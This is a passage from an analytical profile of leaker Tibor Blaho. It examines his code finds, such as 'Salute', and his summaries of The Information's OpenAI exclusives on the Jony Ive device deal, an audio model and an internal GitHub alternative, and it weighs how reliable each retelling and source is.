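TestingCatalog's *OpenAI prepares new ChatGPT Pro Lite tier priced at $100 monthly* (2026) credited Blaho with the discovery this time. But TechRadar's *OpenAI is testing a $100-a-month version of ChatGPT* then credited TestingCatalog with finding the code, as Search Engine Land had done with the advertising strings.

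### Salute

On January 17, five weeks before Pro Lite, Blaho posted a list of changes in ChatGPT's web app. The most prominent was "Salute", with the line "Create tasks with file uploads and track their progress in Salute". The list also included a secure tunnel to MCP servers (programs that connect a chatbot to outside tools and data) and a flag called "is model preferred" on results for local businesses, restaurants and hotels.

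SQ Magazine reproduced the post and said ChatGPT might soon "optimize search results for local businesses", though the name of a flag is weak evidence for that. Windows Report's *OpenAI Tests New ChatGPT Task and Workflow Features Behind the Scenes* repeated BleepingComputer's estimate that the update could arrive "in the coming weeks". OpenAI had used the same words about advertising a day before Blaho's post, and it started its test 24 days after using them. But OpenAI controlled its own schedule, while BleepingComputer was estimating from a list of strings.

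No release under the name Salute was known by December 2026. Salute sounds like a code name, so OpenAI could have put the same functions into another product without using the word, or it could have dropped the idea in February. These outcomes look similar from outside, so the lack of a release under that name doesn't make the find a miss. The flag for local businesses is even harder to judge, since users might never notice whether OpenAI had switched it on. Under a rule that gives every find a year, Salute has until January 17, 2027, but anyone scoring it would first have to decide what counts as Salute.

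## What he passes on from others, and what he says about AI progress

Blaho's own finds get most of the attention, but much of what he posts is other people's news. In March 2025 he summarised an OpenAI Q&A session. Over the following year he summarised at least three exclusives from The Information, about OpenAI's talks to buy a device startup, its new audio model and its alternative to GitHub. Stephanie Palazzolo wrote or co-wrote all three, so she deserves most of the credit for any that proved right.

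These posts appeal to most readers because they give access to paywalled reporting. The Information lets non-subscribers read the first paragraph or two of an exclusive, usually enough to learn the main claim and who made it but not much else. A summary can pass on a price or a target date from the paid part, but it can also leave out the qualifications, and readers without a subscription can't easily check.

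### The device startup

The first exclusive appeared in April 2025. In the free text, The Information says that OpenAI had "in recent weeks" discussed buying a startup Altman was working on with the studio of Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer. It attributes this to two people with direct knowledge of the talks, one of whom said the parties were also discussing partnerships short of a full acquisition.

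That leaves out the price, which most people would want to know next. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly acquire Jony Ive’s AI device startup for $500M+* (2025) repeated The Information's figure of more than $500 million and its warning that OpenAI might settle for a partnership.

OpenAI bought the company the following month, for $6.5 billion according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI Acquires Ex-Apple Designer Jony Ive’s AI Device Startup for $6.5 Billion*. The April report was therefore right about the talks, and its figure of "more than $500 million" was technically right too. But "more than" is easy to drop in a short post, and anyone who remembered the figure as "about $500 million" was wrong by a factor of 13.

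The warning about the partnership was worth including, even though OpenAI later bought the whole company. In April the two sides were only talking, and companies often discuss deals they never make.

### The audio model

The January 2026 exclusive matters more to people guessing at release dates because it contained two. Christoffel quotes it at length in the 9to5Mac article *OpenAI device will be ‘audio-based’ with new ChatGPT models, per report*. OpenAI was working on an audio model that would sound more natural, handle interruptions better and speak while the user was speaking, which its existing models couldn't do. The company was aiming to release the model in the first quarter of 2026, with the device that would eventually use it further off.

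Blaho posted about this story at least twice. His second post named three people involved in the work: Kundan Kumar, a researcher formerly of the chatbot company Character.ai; Ben Newhouse, who led product research; and Jackie Shannon, a ChatGPT product manager. The Star's *OpenAI may want users to start interacting with AI* (2026) also names all three. Such names make a report more concrete and probably more believable, but they aren't evidence of when the model will be ready.

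The retellings agree about the audio model but differ slightly about the device. Christoffel writes that OpenAI wasn't expected to launch it for "about another year", and The Star writes "at least another year". If that year is counted from the start of January 2026, a December launch fits only Christoffel's version. Someone betting on whether the device would appear in 2026 could therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which account of the article they read.

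Soon afterwards, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company was looking at "something in the latter part" of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). He called this the most likely timeline but didn't commit to selling the device in 2026. His statement was free to read and came from a named executive, so by late January it was a better source on the device than any summary of The Information's reporting. It was also vaguer than the headline, since a company can show a device long before it sells one.

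The first-quarter target for the audio model is hard to score. OpenAI could release a new voice model by the end of March without the feature that made this one interesting, the ability to talk over its user, so a fair scorer would need to check for it. The target was also only an aim, so the report could be right even if OpenAI missed it.

### The alternative to GitHub

*OpenAI Is Developing an Internal Alternative to Microsoft’s GitHub* (Palazzolo and Holmes, 2026) was the third exclusive, published on March 3. According to the free portion of The Information's article, OpenAI decided to build its own service for storing and sharing code after a run of GitHub outages.

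Blaho summarized the report about OpenAI's GitHub alternative carefully. He kept its statements that the project was in its early stages and probably wouldn't be finished for months. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI building GitHub alternative after frequent platform outages and disruptions* also reports both points. These qualifications matter most for timing, and someone exaggerating the news would have cut them first.

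Tom's Hardware followed The Information less closely elsewhere. The Information cited two people at large GitHub customers, who described outages that stopped engineers from working for "a few minutes to a few hours". Tom's Hardware wrote that the same two people described outages that stopped OpenAI's engineers in particular from working, for up to "several hours". The free text of The Information's article doesn't say that the two people worked at OpenAI, or that its engineers lost that much time.

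The retellings also differ on whether OpenAI would sell the service. Tom's Hardware wrote that OpenAI "could eventually" sell it, which would make it a competitor of Microsoft, one of its biggest investors. TechSpot wrote that those involved expected to offer it to customers, but labelled the story a rumour and noted that Reuters hadn't independently verified the claims. Readers wouldn't get those caveats from a post that only condensed the original.

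Eight months later, in November, OpenAI (2026) published a description of Pando, its in-house system for storing code and the history of changes to it. In *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 听雨 (2026) links Pando to the March report. The link is plausible, though OpenAI instead emphasizes that its shared code base, and the demands on it, had grown at a "staggering pace". 听雨 explains that an engineer using Codex can prepare several changes at once, and that each one sets off automatic checks that fetch the code again. Outages and growth could both have been reasons for building Pando, since a system under strain fails more often.

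Pando began handling real work in April, according to 听雨, between four and eight weeks after a report that the project was in its early stages and months from completion. The report may have been right, since OpenAI could start using the system before finishing it. But a reader who took "months" in the summary as a forecast of when OpenAI's engineers would start using the system would have guessed too late. OpenAI says the median time to upload a change fell by nearly 80% after the switch.

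The part about customers was only half right by December 2026. On November 4 OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre, whose Code Storage product stores code for other businesses, and bring its work into Codex. The deal still needed regulatory approval. OpenAI was moving towards storing customers' code, as the March report had suggested, but it planned to use a product it was buying.

### Counting sources

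"The Information reports" is a fair attribution for all of these claims, but it covers very different amounts of evidence:

| Claim | People cited by The Information |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had discussed buying the device startup | Two |
| The talks also covered a partnership | One of the same two |
| The device would be largely audio-based | Three |
| The new audio model could speak while the user was speaking | One |
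| OpenAI was building an alternative to GitHub | One |
| GitHub outages had stopped engineers from working for up to a few hours | Two, at large GitHub customers |

When a summary cites only the publication, claims that rest on one person look as solid as the claim that rests on three. The Information has a good record on OpenAI, as its Operator reports showed, and its editors may know more about a source than they print. But one person can be out of date or mistaken about a project, especially about when it will be finished.

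As with the Operator and advertising stories, several articles can rely on one source. The first-quarter target for the audio model appears in Christoffel's article and in The Decoder's *OpenAI merges internal teams to fix audio AI accuracy gap*, but both took it from The Information, which apparently had it from one person. Blaho's summary is easier to count as a further source because readers know him for inspecting app files, and they may assume he has checked a claim when he has only passed it on.

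A single account can also post two independent pieces of evidence. In July 2025 Blaho shared a screenshot of Wei's remark about GPT-5 and, a few hours later, the model name from the public code. An employee's statement and a trace in a file can't both be wrong for the same reason, so together they were better evidence than either alone. OpenAI's repetition of Wei's remark added much less.

Unlike a summary, the screenshot also kept Wei's wording. Wei announced that an experimental OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In the same post, he warned that this wasn't GPT-5 and that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything as good at mathematics for "several months" (as BGR quotes him) or "many months" (in OpenAI's version). Both parts of a summary like "GPT-5 soon, gold at the Olympiad" would have been accurate, but together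 they would have led people to expect the gold-medal model soon.

### Credit

Blaho seems to read The Information and pass on what it reports. The free openings of its device and GitHub articles don't mention him, as one would expect, since he was summarising reporting that was already done. It is unclear whether The Information has credited him for a find of his own. Newsletters do use him as a source. Shopifreaks, for example, printed his follow-up post about advertising under his name.

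### His own views

Blaho isn't known to have published a forecast of AI progress or a position on AI safety or governance. His Read.cv profile, where he calls himself a "technology lover" who likes learning new things, gives no opinion on these subjects, and the articles that cite him don't quote one. His guess about where ads would appear in ChatGPT was a view about one product, and sharing Wei's remark doesn't show what he expected of GPT-5.
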